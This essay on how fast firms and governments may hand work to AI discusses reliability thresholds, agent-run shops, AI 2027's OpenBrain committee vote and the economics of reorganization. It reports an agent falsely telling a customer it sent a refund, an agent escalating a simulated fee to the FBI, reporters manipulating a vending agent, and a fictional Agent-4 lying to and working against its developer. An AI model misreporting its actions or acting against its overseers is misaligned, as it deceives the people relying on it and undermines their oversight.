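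*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures from inside OpenAI and Google with estimates of how the same models would score on METR's test. At 80% success, the METR-based time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's numbers imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work also doubled every four months, they would be only 20 months behind METR's. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. If the gap is growing, most of the waiting times above would be too short.

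Four months of data from one company is weak evidence for a trend. Naam also had to estimate the METR horizons from the models' scores on other tests. Employees may give agents harder work as the agents improve, or ask for things that nobody could do, which would keep the internal success rate low. Still, agents' success rates on a firm's own work are a better guide to when firms will stop checking than their scores on a test with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

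### Agents in charge of small businesses

Someone who runs a business makes hundreds of connected decisions without being given a list of requirements. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put a version of Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. In this experiment, called Project Vend, Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people refilled the shelves. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist, and didn't take up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15.

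Later that year, with newer models and better tools, the shop mostly stopped losing money. Part of the improvement came from making the AI look up prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer, a check that a machine could carry out.

When the *Wall Street Journal* put a similar AI-run vending machine in its newsroom, reporters persuaded it to give away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation, and it ended more than $1,000 in debt. An error rate measured with honest customers may therefore greatly understate how often the AI will err once people can profit from its errors. The pump company's suppliers would profit from learning what makes its AI buyer agree to a higher price, so the AI would probably need a lower error rate in tests than the formula suggests.

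Average profits can also hide serious failures from an owner who checks nothing else. Andon Labs' Vending-Bench simulates a vending machine business that starts with $500. In the original tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But in its worst run it sold nothing, decided to close the business and tried to report the simulation's daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 made about $8,000 in a newer version that lasts a simulated year, but it also told a customer it had sent a refund when it had not.

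In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to a real shop, giving an agent a three-year lease in San Francisco and asking it to make a profit. The agent hired people to work there. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, mentions that the business professor Ethan Mollick, who calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", asked it to start a profitable business. These projects come closer to AI management than anything in the office tests, but they are small enough for the owners to afford the mistakes, so they can't show how an AI would perform where one bad decision costs $100,000.

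### Chace's story of a single threshold

Calum Chace, a writer on AI, has imagined AI crossing every firm's reliability threshold almost at once. In his story, most people in 2033 make their living by guiding AI agents, which still need someone to correct them. Then, within a few days of one another, several AI companies release agents that have as much common sense as an adult human and can do any task a person can without supervision. Some firms adopt them immediately and keep only a handful of people to set strategy, and their competitors have to follow or go bankrupt. Within months, AI has taken over most jobs in most companies in the developed world.

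In this story, the change starts with the new agents, and competition then spreads it. Firms had faced the same competitors for years but kept their staff because the old agents weren't reliable enough. Chace thinks today's AI is unreliable mainly because it lacks context and common sense. If he is right that one missing ability causes mistakes in billing, purchasing and law, AI that has it could become reliable enough for many kinds of work at once. Firms could then trust it as they already trust experienced people, without checking everything it does.

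The rise in the Remote Labor Index from under 5% to 41.3% somewhat supports this view, because the projects come from very different fields. But Chace's story depends on a much larger jump, and on firms recognizing within weeks that the new agents are reliable, even at jobs where mistakes take years to appear.

Without such a jump, the thresholds would spread the handover over several years. Suppose the pump company stops checking cardboard orders when the error rate falls to 25% and casting orders when it falls to 0.5%. If the AI's horizon doubles every four months, the gap between the two is about two years under a constant failure rate and about four years on METR's curve. At the older pace of seven months, the gap is between three and a half and seven years.

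An agent's horizon also varies with the kind of work, and METR expects it to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If an agent's horizon were a thousand times as long in one field as in another, it would be ten doublings behind in the weaker field, or more than three years at the faster pace. Where AI is weak and mistakes are expensive, people could therefore keep checking its work for seven or eight years after the first department had stopped. That is much slower than in Chace's story, but a handover that takes decades would need slower progress or some other obstacle.

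### Mistakes that every copy makes

The formula treats errors as independent. That is reasonable for ten human buyers, who rarely all make the same mistake on the same day, but copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake together because they respond to the same situation in the same way.

Suppose the pump company's AI places 1,000 orders a month with an error rate of 0.5%. The company might get five bad orders every month, which it can easily absorb. Or it might get none for years and then 1,000 in one month, because a supplier changed its website and every copy of the AI misread the new prices. If this happens once in 200 months, the average is the same, but the second pattern could close the factory. If several pump makers use the same model, they might all run out of seals at once and find none for sale. Errors that happen together cause a larger average loss than scattered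 ones, so the error rate has to be lower before the firm can safely stop checking.

Using AI as the reviewer has the same problem. If one reviewer catches 80% of errors and a second, working independently, catches 80% of the rest, only 4% get past both, but if the second is a copy that misses the same errors, 20% get through. In Project Vend's later phase, Anthropic added an AI manager to control the shopkeeper, but both were versions of Claude, and the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. In Epoch AI's November trial, models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious weakness in a reviewer.

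Firms could have a different company's model review the work, although models trained on similar data may miss some of the same errors. But when every copy of a model makes the same error, its developer can correct them all at once. Repeated errors should therefore quickly become rarer, while a new kind of error can still affect every order before anyone notices.

### Whether any time horizon is long enough

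Kokotajlo's choice of a one-year time horizon as the threshold for an Automated Coder may be wrong. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project conceded that it was unclear what time horizon would be enough, or whether any finite horizon would be.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as one task. METR wouldn't count a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a 1,000-hour task, because people could divide them up and work on them at the same time. Most of the purchasing department's work is similar, since it consists of thousands of short orders a year. An AI with a horizon of a few hours might handle these if it were reliable enough. But the department also has to notice when a foundry's quality declines over several years, and no fixed task length covers every such problem that might arise.

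The AI Futures Project now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. In November, Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated the share of research tasks that AI has automated. Uplift is easier to connect to a company's output than the time horizon, but it can be high even when people still check all of the AI's work.

The pump company's most useful evidence is probably its own records. If its buyers write down every order they correct and what the mistake would have cost, the company can estimate the error rate and the loss per error for each kind of purchase. It has to start keeping these records while the buyers are still reviewing orders, because once they stop, it will learn only about the mistakes that cause trouble.

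## Handover as a deliberate choice by executives and governments

Two pump companies with identical records of their AI's mistakes could still choose to stop reviewing its work at different times. Once the AI is good enough at buying cardboard, one owner might end the review that afternoon, while the other keeps it for five years because she likes to know that somebody is checking. If both companies are still in business five years later, then the owners' preferences determined when each review ended, rather than competition or the AI's abilities.

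A handover is a deliberate choice if the decision-maker could have done otherwise and survived. If not, the decision-maker yielded to pressure. Surviving means staying in business for a firm, keeping the job for an executive, and keeping the country safe from its rivals for a government. Motives don't matter, so a handover can count as yielding to pressure even if the executive loves automation, or as a deliberate choice even if the executive blames competition.

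Even in a monopoly, a handover to AI can be a deliberate choice for some of the people or bodies involved and not for others. If a country's only pump maker replaces its purchasing staff with AI, the firm has made a choice, because it would survive without automating. But if the shareholders would have dismissed the chief executive for keeping the staff, they made the choice and she yielded to pressure.

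Suppose a founder hands her pump business over to AI in 2027 because she believes AI should run companies, although her rivals would not have forced her to until 2030. The handover is a deliberate choice because she could have waited. But the company would have been AI-run by 2030 anyway, so her belief only brought the handover forward by three years.

If a government orders its manufacturers to adopt AI management because a rival state has done so, the manufacturers have no choice. Whether the government had a choice depends on how much the country would have lost by refusing. The research organization RAND modeled an economy from 2025 to 2045 and found that it would grow an average of 3.8 percentage points faster a year with autonomous agents than with AI limited to tools. After ten years, a country that stuck to tools would be about 30% poorer than it could have been. That is a large loss,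 and a rival might spend its extra wealth on weapons, but many countries survive next to much richer ones. RAND also assumes that the agents are safe, so it may overstate the loss from refusing them.

Governments tend to describe such decisions as forced. When President Trump postponed an order on AI oversight, he said America was leading China and he didn't want to get in the way of that lead, according to JBizNews' *Trump Pulls AI Oversight Order at the Last Minute*. A leading country can usually give up some of its lead without falling behind, so by this definition his choice was deliberate, even though rivalry was his reason for it.

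### The vote at OpenBrain

The best-known decision in any of the scenarios is a committee vote in *AI 2027*. In October 2027, a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, may be working against the company. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their colleagues answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. A switch of two votes separates the story's two endings, in which the committee votes either 6–4 to carry on or 6–4 to slow down.

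If the committee carries on, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. If it slows down, OpenBrain questions isolated copies of Agent-4, catches them telling contradictory lies and shuts the model down. Its replacement speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and the company loses its lead. The President then forces five American rivals to stop their most advanced projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's supply rises from 20% to 50%. This wins back the lead, and superintelligence arrives four months later than it does if the committee carries on.

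OpenBrain could therefore have stopped and survived, but only if a government had been willing to close down its competitors. Its leaders had considered a pause in September without that help, and worried that pausing would give China the lead.

A later decision is more clearly a choice. In the ending where the race continues, China offers unprecedented concessions in November in exchange for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain is three months ahead by then, and its leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" He agrees with them, although as far as anyone in the story knows, he could have signed the treaty and kept the country safe.

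The two 6–4 votes don't mean that a real committee would be evenly divided. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending of *AI 2027* first, because it seemed most plausible to them. They then looked for the most likely way people could stay in control from the same starting point. They say they don't endorse many of the choices in either ending.

How freely a leading company can choose also depends on how far ahead it is. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) retells the story with two strong American competitors, each only one month behind OpenBrain. If it takes six weeks to find out whether a suspicious model is dangerous, a company with a two-month lead can stop to investigate and still be ahead, but a company with a one-month lead ends up two weeks behind. OpenBrain now also has two companies to persuade, in addition to China.

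### Laboratories that want someone else to stop them

Real AI labs have begun to describe their situation in much the same way. On July 28, 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message, according to *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026). Experts told Fortune (2026) that no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals.

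Companies have survived with models months behind the best, but a laboratory that has promised to pay for enormous data centers may be less able to fall behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI build-out as the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, and a company that paused might be unable to pay its share. So it is hard to tell from outside whether these laboratories are yielding to pressure or choosing to stay in front.

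In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, describes a model in which this is true only some of the time. Two firms race toward a disaster, and neither is sure that the other is rational enough to stop. When trust is low, they always race to ruin. When trust is high, the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes very small. In between, stopping together and racing to ruin are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. A firm in that middle range would stop if it expected its rival to, so a public commitment or a phone call between their chief executives could change the result.

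Better monitoring can backfire in this model. If a laboratory can find out quickly that its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting for proof and may prefer to wait. If its rival reasons the same way, neither stops first. Monitoring helps again once it is fast enough that a laboratory gains almost nothing by cheating.

### Ten more years before superintelligence

*AI 2040: Plan A* depends on monitoring of that kind. In the scenario, an American president offers China a deal in 2028 or 2029, under which both countries move their AI chips to data centers that the other side can audit. *Plan A* estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. The governments then set a common limit on AI capabilities, raise it together in the early 2030s, and stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as good as the best human experts. Researchers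 spend the following years working out how to make smarter AI safe.

Meanwhile, companies can use anything below the ceiling. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the economy grows by about 85% in 2032–33. Countries then agree to limit growth to one doubling a year through a cap-and-trade system for the use of computing power. According to a footnote in the scenario, quoted by a reader under the AI Futures Project's announcement, average wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, or between seven and eight doublings. People live on a "citizen's dividend" paid out of this growth, since few still have jobs.

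| Path | Who decides | Superintelligence | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | A committee, 6–4 | December 2027 | By late 2029, nearly everyone is idle or pretending to work |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | The same committee, 6–4 the other way | April 2028 | In 2029, AI and robots are a few years from doing almost everything |
| *Plan A* | The American and Chinese governments | 2040 | By 2036–37, 8% of Americans have jobs |

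The deal in *Plan A* mostly limits how capable AI may become. How much work firms may give it is a separate decision, so people can lose their jobs long before superintelligence arrives. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* also treats the speed of technical progress and how much autonomy people will grant AI as separate open questions.

OpenBrain automates its own research first, and the rest of the economy follows. The deal in *Plan A* roughly reverses that order. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that it would be much better if AI companies automated other people's jobs first and their own last. Under the deal, AI could be running a pump company several years before it is allowed to design its own successors without limits.

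Under a ceiling on AI capability, a pump maker's managers might have no more choice about handover than they would in an uncontrolled race. Every pump maker can buy AI up to the ceiling, so one that keeps slow human approvals still faces the same rivals with the same advantages. The ceiling keeps careful laboratories from being overtaken, but it doesn't protect careful pump makers. To slow the handover in ordinary firms, governments would need a different rule, such as requiring a person to approve certain decisions.

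A lower ceiling on AI's abilities would leave more work to people, though perhaps less than one might hope. Kokotajlo thinks that AI frozen at its present abilities would still transform the economy about as much as the internet did, over 20 years. The venture capitalist Albert Wenger argues on his blog, Continuations, that businesses are years away from absorbing what current models can do. These are judgments, but plausible ones, since firms could keep finding uses for a frozen model long after laboratories stopped developing better ones. A freeze would prevent the handover of work that today's models do badly, which includes most management.

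Rivalry also limits the governments' choices. Astral Codex Ten points out that if America's economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would grow ninefold in a decade. Neither country could safely fall that far behind, so they cap growth together.

*Plan A* describes such a deal, but its authors don't expect one. Timewell (2026) reports that they put the chance of *Plan A* itself at 3–15%, compared with 5–20% for anything like it, and that they consider "Plan D", in which the race continues, the most likely path at 25–50%.

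The AI Futures Project's ordinary forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, so they can't show that companies and governments are powerless to slow it. The group estimates that their decisions could delay AI by anywhere from four months, if one company slows down while competing with a rival, to ten years, if two governments slow down together.

### What companies decided in 2025 and 2026

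Executives have already made many smaller decisions of this kind. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told his teams to show why AI couldn't do a job before they asked to hire anyone for it. Later that month Luis von Ahn declared the language-learning company Duolingo "AI-first" and said it would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could handle.

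Orders like these shift the burden of proof. Instead of having to show that AI is good enough to replace a person, a manager under Lütke's rule has to show that it isn't before hiring one. Since the evidence is often unclear, managers will use AI in many cases where they would otherwise have chosen a person, even though the AI is the same. Both companies were growing quickly when they issued the orders and could have waited, so these were deliberate choices. Within a month, after users complained, von Ahn softened his order, writing that he didn't see AI as replacing Duolingo's employees and that the company was hiring as fast as before.

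Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in installments, announced in early 2024 that an AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer service chats. It said the assistant did as much work as 700 full-time agents and had cut the average time to resolve a problem from 11 minutes to less than two. The company had stopped hiring, and its staff shrank from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to 3,400 two years later. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. The company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

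Klarna's recruiting of human agents was a smaller retreat from AI than many people thought. By late 2025 the company said its AI assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before the recruiting began. Klarna seems to have found that the assistant could handle most conversations well enough but not the rest, and to have revised its view of AI's abilities more than its willingness to use AI. Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a plainer mistake. In July 2025 it announced 45 job cuts because a voice bot was taking calls, and in August it withdrew them and admitted that it still needed the people.

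It is harder to establish whether firms under similar pressure chose differently, because no two firms are under quite the same pressure. Still, two firms made contrasting decisions in February 2026. Jack Dorsey cut the payments company Block from more than 10,000 people to fewer than 6,000, citing what AI had made possible. He wrote that the business was strong and that he could have made the cuts gradually, but would rather act now than be forced to later. In the same month, IBM said it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States, including for jobs that people expected AI to take.

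Dorsey closely resembles the founder who automates early out of conviction. He and his co-founder control most of the shareholders' votes, so nobody could easily have dismissed him for waiting. AI may not explain all of the cut, since Block had more than doubled its staff since 2019 and might have shrunk anyway. Klarna, which competes with Block's installment business, reduced its staff over two years by not replacing people who left. The two rivals moved so differently and both stayed in business, which suggests that competition did not dictate the pace.

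These cases suggest that firms in 2025 and 2026 could choose when to hand work to AI, within a range of at least a couple of years. They are much weaker evidence about later years, because the AI of 2025 saved most firms fairly little, and a firm can turn down a small saving for a long time.

### Is the direction of automation chosen?

Some economists think society can choose what kind of work AI does, as well as when it starts. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford distinguishes AI that imitates people, and so replaces them, from AI that helps them do things they couldn't do before. If someone had automated every job in ancient Greece, he argues, the Greeks would have had free pottery and tunics but no vaccines or jet engines, because most of the gains since then came from doing new things. The trap is that replaceable workers lose their bargaining power, and then the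 political power they would need to change course. Brynjolfsson thinks engineers, executives and policymakers have too much incentive to favor AI that imitates people, partly because governments tax labor more heavily than capital.

At the pump company, AI that imitates people would place the buyers' orders and could save at most the buyers' salaries. AI that helps the buyers might search thirty years of warranty claims for the foundries whose castings crack in cold weather, which no buyer has time to do. A forecast based on how many jobs AI can affect won't distinguish between these uses. Knowledge at Wharton reports that generative AI could affect jobs that account for 40% of American labor income, but the economist Kent Smetters stresses that these jobs may become more productive instead of disappearing.

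Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson make a similar argument from history in *Power and Progress* (2023). Mechanized spinning and weaving did little to raise British workers' wages for decades. Early twentieth-century car factories also automated some tasks, but they created many new ones, and wages rose. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the difference largely to who had the power to decide how to use the machines. They especially criticize what Acemoglu calls "so-so" automation, such as supermarket self-checkouts, which replaces workers while barely raising productivity.

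The usual reply is that competition forces these decisions, and a firm that helps its workers will lose to one that replaces them. Which side is right depends largely on how much replacing them saves. Suppose the pump company charges $100 for a pump that costs $90 to make, including $27 in wages, of which $1.80 goes to purchasing staff. If its rivals use AI to cut their purchasing wages by 80% and keep the same profit margin, their price falls to about $98.40. The company can match that price, keep all its purchasing staff and still earn $8.40 a pump instead of $10.

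If the rivals cut all their wages by 80%, their price falls to $76, and a company that matches it while keeping its staff loses $14 on every pump. So a firm can choose to keep people in one department almost indefinitely, but it loses that choice as rivals automate more of the business. Acemoglu and Johnson's self-checkouts resemble automation of a single department, while the AI in the fastest scenarios resembles automation across the whole business.

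Brynjolfsson, Acemoglu and Johnson want governments to change taxes and research funding so that helping workers pays better than replacing them, rather than rely on individual firms to hold out. At $76 a pump, that would take a very large subsidy or tax, and foreign pump makers would have to face it too. Influencing what AI companies build would be much cheaper, because the pump company can only buy the AI that somebody sells. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can replace its own researchers, and when a cheaper version goes on sale, the pump company's managers are choosing among products shaped by that decision.

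## Why reorganizing firms around AI could take decades

The pump company can have an AI running the same afternoon it buys one, but reorganizing so that the AI saves much work takes longer. Someone has to write down which foundries are reliable, connect the stock records to the ordering software, decide who answers when a supplier complains, and find new work for the buyers. Economists call this complementary investment, the spending on redesign, data, training and new routines that a technology needs before it yields a return. The main argument for a slow handover is that people and organizations limit how fast this work gets done, however good the AI becomes.

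Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that reorganizing firms around AI could take decades. Their median forecast is that AI will transform the economy over a similar period.

### Four stages with different speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor use "invention" to mean developing new AI methods, such as language models, and "innovation" to mean turning those methods into products. "Adoption" is a decision to use a product, and "diffusion" is its spread through the economy. In September 2025, in a newsletter also called AI as Normal Technology, they arrived at four stages by separating the time people need to learn a product from the organizational and legal changes it may require.

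| Stage | At the pump company | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Nothing, since AI laboratories do this | Experiments, computing power and new ideas |
| Products | A software supplier offers a purchasing agent | Testing in real use, where rare mistakes show up |
| Early adoption | Buyers learn what to give the agent and what to check | How fast people change their habits |
| Adaptation | The company drops approvals, changes jobs and rewrites its supply contracts | Agreement between departments, suppliers and sometimes regulators |

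Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* give programming examples of a product (an AI code editor) and of early adoption (people making simple apps for themselves).

Suppose invention takes two years, making a product takes one, early adoption takes three and adaptation takes fifteen, for a total of 21 years. If AI research becomes ten times as fast, invention takes about ten weeks and the total falls to just over 19 years. If adaptation becomes three times as fast instead, it takes five years and the total falls to 11.

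A slow forecast therefore doesn't require AI progress to slow down. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, saying that the disappointment was no reason to accept their view and that a breakthrough the next day would be no reason to reject it. But the forecast does require adaptation to stay slow while AI improves.

Reorganizing firms around AI could take decades partly because AI often speeds up work that wasn't causing delays. Earlier technology has already removed many of the delays that software can fix, and Narayanan and Kapoor find that the remaining ones tend to come from regulation or other outside constraints. The pump company already sends its orders electronically, and no purchasing agent can make the foundry pour castings faster. Even very expensive delays can last. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century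 technology.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis of the argument, argues that slow adoption also slows invention, because developers need lessons from real use to improve a product. Self-driving cars took two decades because developers had to test each version on real roads, whereas the program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so driving doesn't inherently require decades of data, and future AI may learn from far fewer examples.

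AI research doesn't seem to need the loop. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025, even though most other firms had barely reorganized during that period. The loop is more plausible for jobs like purchasing, where a firm can find out whether a new foundry is any good only by buying from it.

### Electric motors and telephone operators

The economic historian Paul David gave the classic account of slow adaptation in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still provided only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed 50% around 1919, and manufacturing productivity didn't rise quickly until the 1920s. David estimated that the spread of motors accounted for about half of that decade's acceleration in productivity growth.

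In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned shafts under the ceilings, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. Builders stacked the floors to keep the shafts short, and the machines had to stand wherever the shafts ran. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left everything else in place, which saved some fuel. They gained much more by giving each machine its own motor. They could then put the whole factory on one floor, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one for repairs while the others ran. But this usually meant a new building, and an owner whose old building was sound had good reason to keep using it.

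The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam's gains, too, came slowly, arriving only after 1830, more than half a century after James Watt's engine (cited in IMF 2025). The industries that used steam were at first too small to affect the whole economy, and firms had to move their workers into factories. Computers later required firms to reorganize their administration.

If the pump company has an AI draft orders but sends them to the same people for the same approvals, it is acting much like the factory owners who replaced the engine but kept the shafts. But the economist Paul Krugman thinks two other precedents deserve as much weight as electrification: the postwar productivity boom, which didn't come from radical new technology, and the computer boom of the 1990s and 2000s, which ended disappointingly early. A firm could spend years reorganizing around AI and gain less than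 the factories did.

AT&T's replacement of its telephone operators is closer to a handover to AI, because a machine took over a job from people inside one company. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross describe it in *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation* (2021). Operators once made up more than half of AT&T's workforce. The first automatic exchange opened in Indiana in 1892, but AT&T didn't begin large-scale conversion until 1919 and replaced its last manual exchange in 1978.

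Feigenbaum and Gross attribute much of the delay to the number of other tasks that depended on the operators. AT&T had built its whole system around the manual switchboard. Besides connecting calls, operators recorded the charges for long-distance calls and helped callers who didn't know the number. To replace them, the company had to make several changes, each of little use without the others: give customers dial telephones, revise its numbering, and change how it billed calls and repaired equipment.

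This kind of dependence can turn a fairly short delay into a long one. If each of the pump company's five departments (purchasing, production, sales, finance and hiring) takes two years to reorganize, the whole company takes two years if they can all change at once, but ten if each has to wait for the one before.

The sixty years AT&T took to automate still overstate how long reorganization takes. Operators became more expensive as cities grew, because 100 telephones can form 4,950 pairs, while 10,000 can form about 50 million. Automatic switching therefore saved money first in the largest cities, and operators remained cheaper in small towns for decades. The delay in those towns reflected cost rather than difficulty reorganizing. AT&T also had little competition for local calls, and some smaller telephone companies automated well before it did.

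### Why reorganization looks like a loss at first

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why a firm that is reorganizing successfully can appear to be getting worse. If the pump company has 200 employees making 1,000 pumps a week and moves ten of them to redesigning the work, 5% fewer people make pumps and output falls to 950. The company still pays 200 people, so its measured output per employee also falls by 5%.

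The company is building something of value, but its accounts don't record new routines as they would a new machine. If the redesign takes two years and the 200 employees can then make 1,100 pumps a week, the company recovers its lost output after one more year. On a graph, its measured productivity dips and then climbs past its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J. This measure understates the company's performance during the redesign and overstates it later, when the new routines contribute to output but nobody counts them as an input.

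Some evidence of this pattern comes from American factories. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by Kristina McElheran, Mu-Jeung Yang and colleagues, uses Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021. It finds that factories that adopted AI became less productive in the short run, with the losses concentrated in older businesses. Earlier adopters that survived later grew faster. These factories used older kinds of AI, so the size of their losses may be a poor guide to how large the losses from adopting agents will be.

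Competition pushes firms to adopt AI, but it can also leave some of them unable to afford the dip while they reorganize around it. The company normally earns $10,000 a week by selling pumps at $100 each, with $27 in wages and $63 in other costs per pump. If it pays the same total wages but makes 5% fewer pumps, its weekly profit falls to $8,150. A rival that normally earned only $1 a pump would lose money throughout the redesign.

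The J-curve also means that firms with disappointing results may still be reorganizing. They could be halfway through a useful redesign or wasting their money, and their output alone isn't enough to tell which.

### A slow handover from the 2020s to 2041

*Looking back from 2041* shows how complementary investment might stretch a handover over about fifteen years.

| Period | What happens |
|---|---|
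| Mid-to-late 2020s | Workers consult AI every day. Firms collect data on what they want from each task and rearrange work to suit automation. |
| Early to mid-2030s | AI begins to advise firms on what to automate next. People check the results at first, then mostly decide how the workflows fit together. |
| 2032 | The first companies without human workers appear, but they are mostly gimmicks. |
| Mid-to-late 2030s | Management layers disappear, and many slow adopters close because they can't compete on price. |
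| Late 2030s | Cheap general-purpose robots take over many of the remaining physical jobs. |
| 2041 | A clear majority of new companies are essentially AI-run. |

The pump company might spend the late 2020s recording why its buyers choose one foundry over another. By 2033 an AI could use those records to suggest which approvals to drop, and a few years later the company might have no purchasing manager. A competitor that still had ten buyers and a manager in 2037 would have higher costs and might close.

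Firms in the story automate their existing workflows before they can automate the design of new ones. Management consultancies lead in designing new workflows because they have some of the best data on what worked in different circumstances. The largest companies also have a lot of this data, which helps them start new firms. The economy moves toward huge conglomerates until regulators break some of them up. A firm's progress thus depends on knowing how to organize automated work as well as on the AI.

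The scenario combines slow reorganization with fairly slow AI. Technological progress in 2030–35 is only 1.5 to 2 times as fast as a decade earlier, and research is among the last kinds of work to be fully automated, whereas in *AI 2027* it is among the first. We therefore can't infer from the scenario how long firms would take to reorganize with much better AI. But it suggests that they would reorganize faster once AI could help, since management disappears within about five years of AI starting to advise on automation.

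### Using AI and reorganizing around it

Surveys give very different figures for how many firms use AI. Around the start of 2026, about 18% of American firms said in the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey that they used it, up from about 10% a few months earlier. Much of the increase came from the Bureau changing its question from whether firms used AI in producing goods or services to whether they used it in any business function.

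In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in America, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that about 70% of firms used AI. The Census Bureau's figure is lower partly because it counts every firm equally, and most American firms are tiny. But the surveyed executives used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average, and more than 80% of firms reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

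Many firms use AI, but fewer have changed how they work. In a survey that the consulting firm McKinsey published in March 2025, 78% of respondents said their organizations used AI in at least one business function. Among those whose organizations used generative AI, 21% said they had fundamentally redesigned at least some workflows. That answer would be accurate even if a company had redesigned only one team's work, so the share of firms that had reorganized around AI was probably much lower.

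Narayanan and Kapoor summarize the difference between releasing AI and people adopting it as "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. The AI Futures Project objects that time spent is a poor measure of importance, because an official could settle a country's tariffs in one session with a chatbot. That objection holds for a single decision, but a purchasing department that uses AI for 3% of its hours has probably not handed over much of its work.

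Firms that succeed with a small trial often struggle to extend it. The Harvard Business School AI Institute and Microsoft brought together leaders from a dozen global organizations to discuss how to turn successful local pilots into standard practice across a company (*Why Your AI Strategy May Be Failing*). According to a commentary in Fortune (2025), the problem is that firms add AI to their existing workflows without changing how they make decisions, which leaves individual users to judge the output and manage the errors. Good management may help. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge explains that firms with a habit of continuous improvement can learn from a pilot, and that shared performance targets help departments agree on where to use AI.

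Another possible reason firms have reorganized so little is that the AI wasn't good enough. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, quotes the AI researcher François Chollet's claim that AI couldn't yet do any 2022 job from end to end because it couldn't operate without supervision. If Chollet was right, firms had little reason to remove their supervisors, and the fact that they didn't is evidence about AI's reliability rather than about how quickly organizations change.

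A fairer test would use work that AI already does well enough. Klarna's assistant handled two thirds of the company's customer service chats within a month of launch, which is extremely fast by AT&T's standards. But most chats can be handled independently of each other, and customers didn't need new equipment. Handing over purchasing or production, where one department's decisions affect the others, would probably take longer.

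### Can AI speed up its own adoption?

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the slow spread of older AI is a poor guide to how language models will spread. Narayanan and Kapoor had used the example of software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. To adopt such a tool, a hospital had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, connect the software to its systems and train its doctors. With ChatGPT, a doctor can type in a treatment plan and ask what is missing, without involving the hospital. The paper cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

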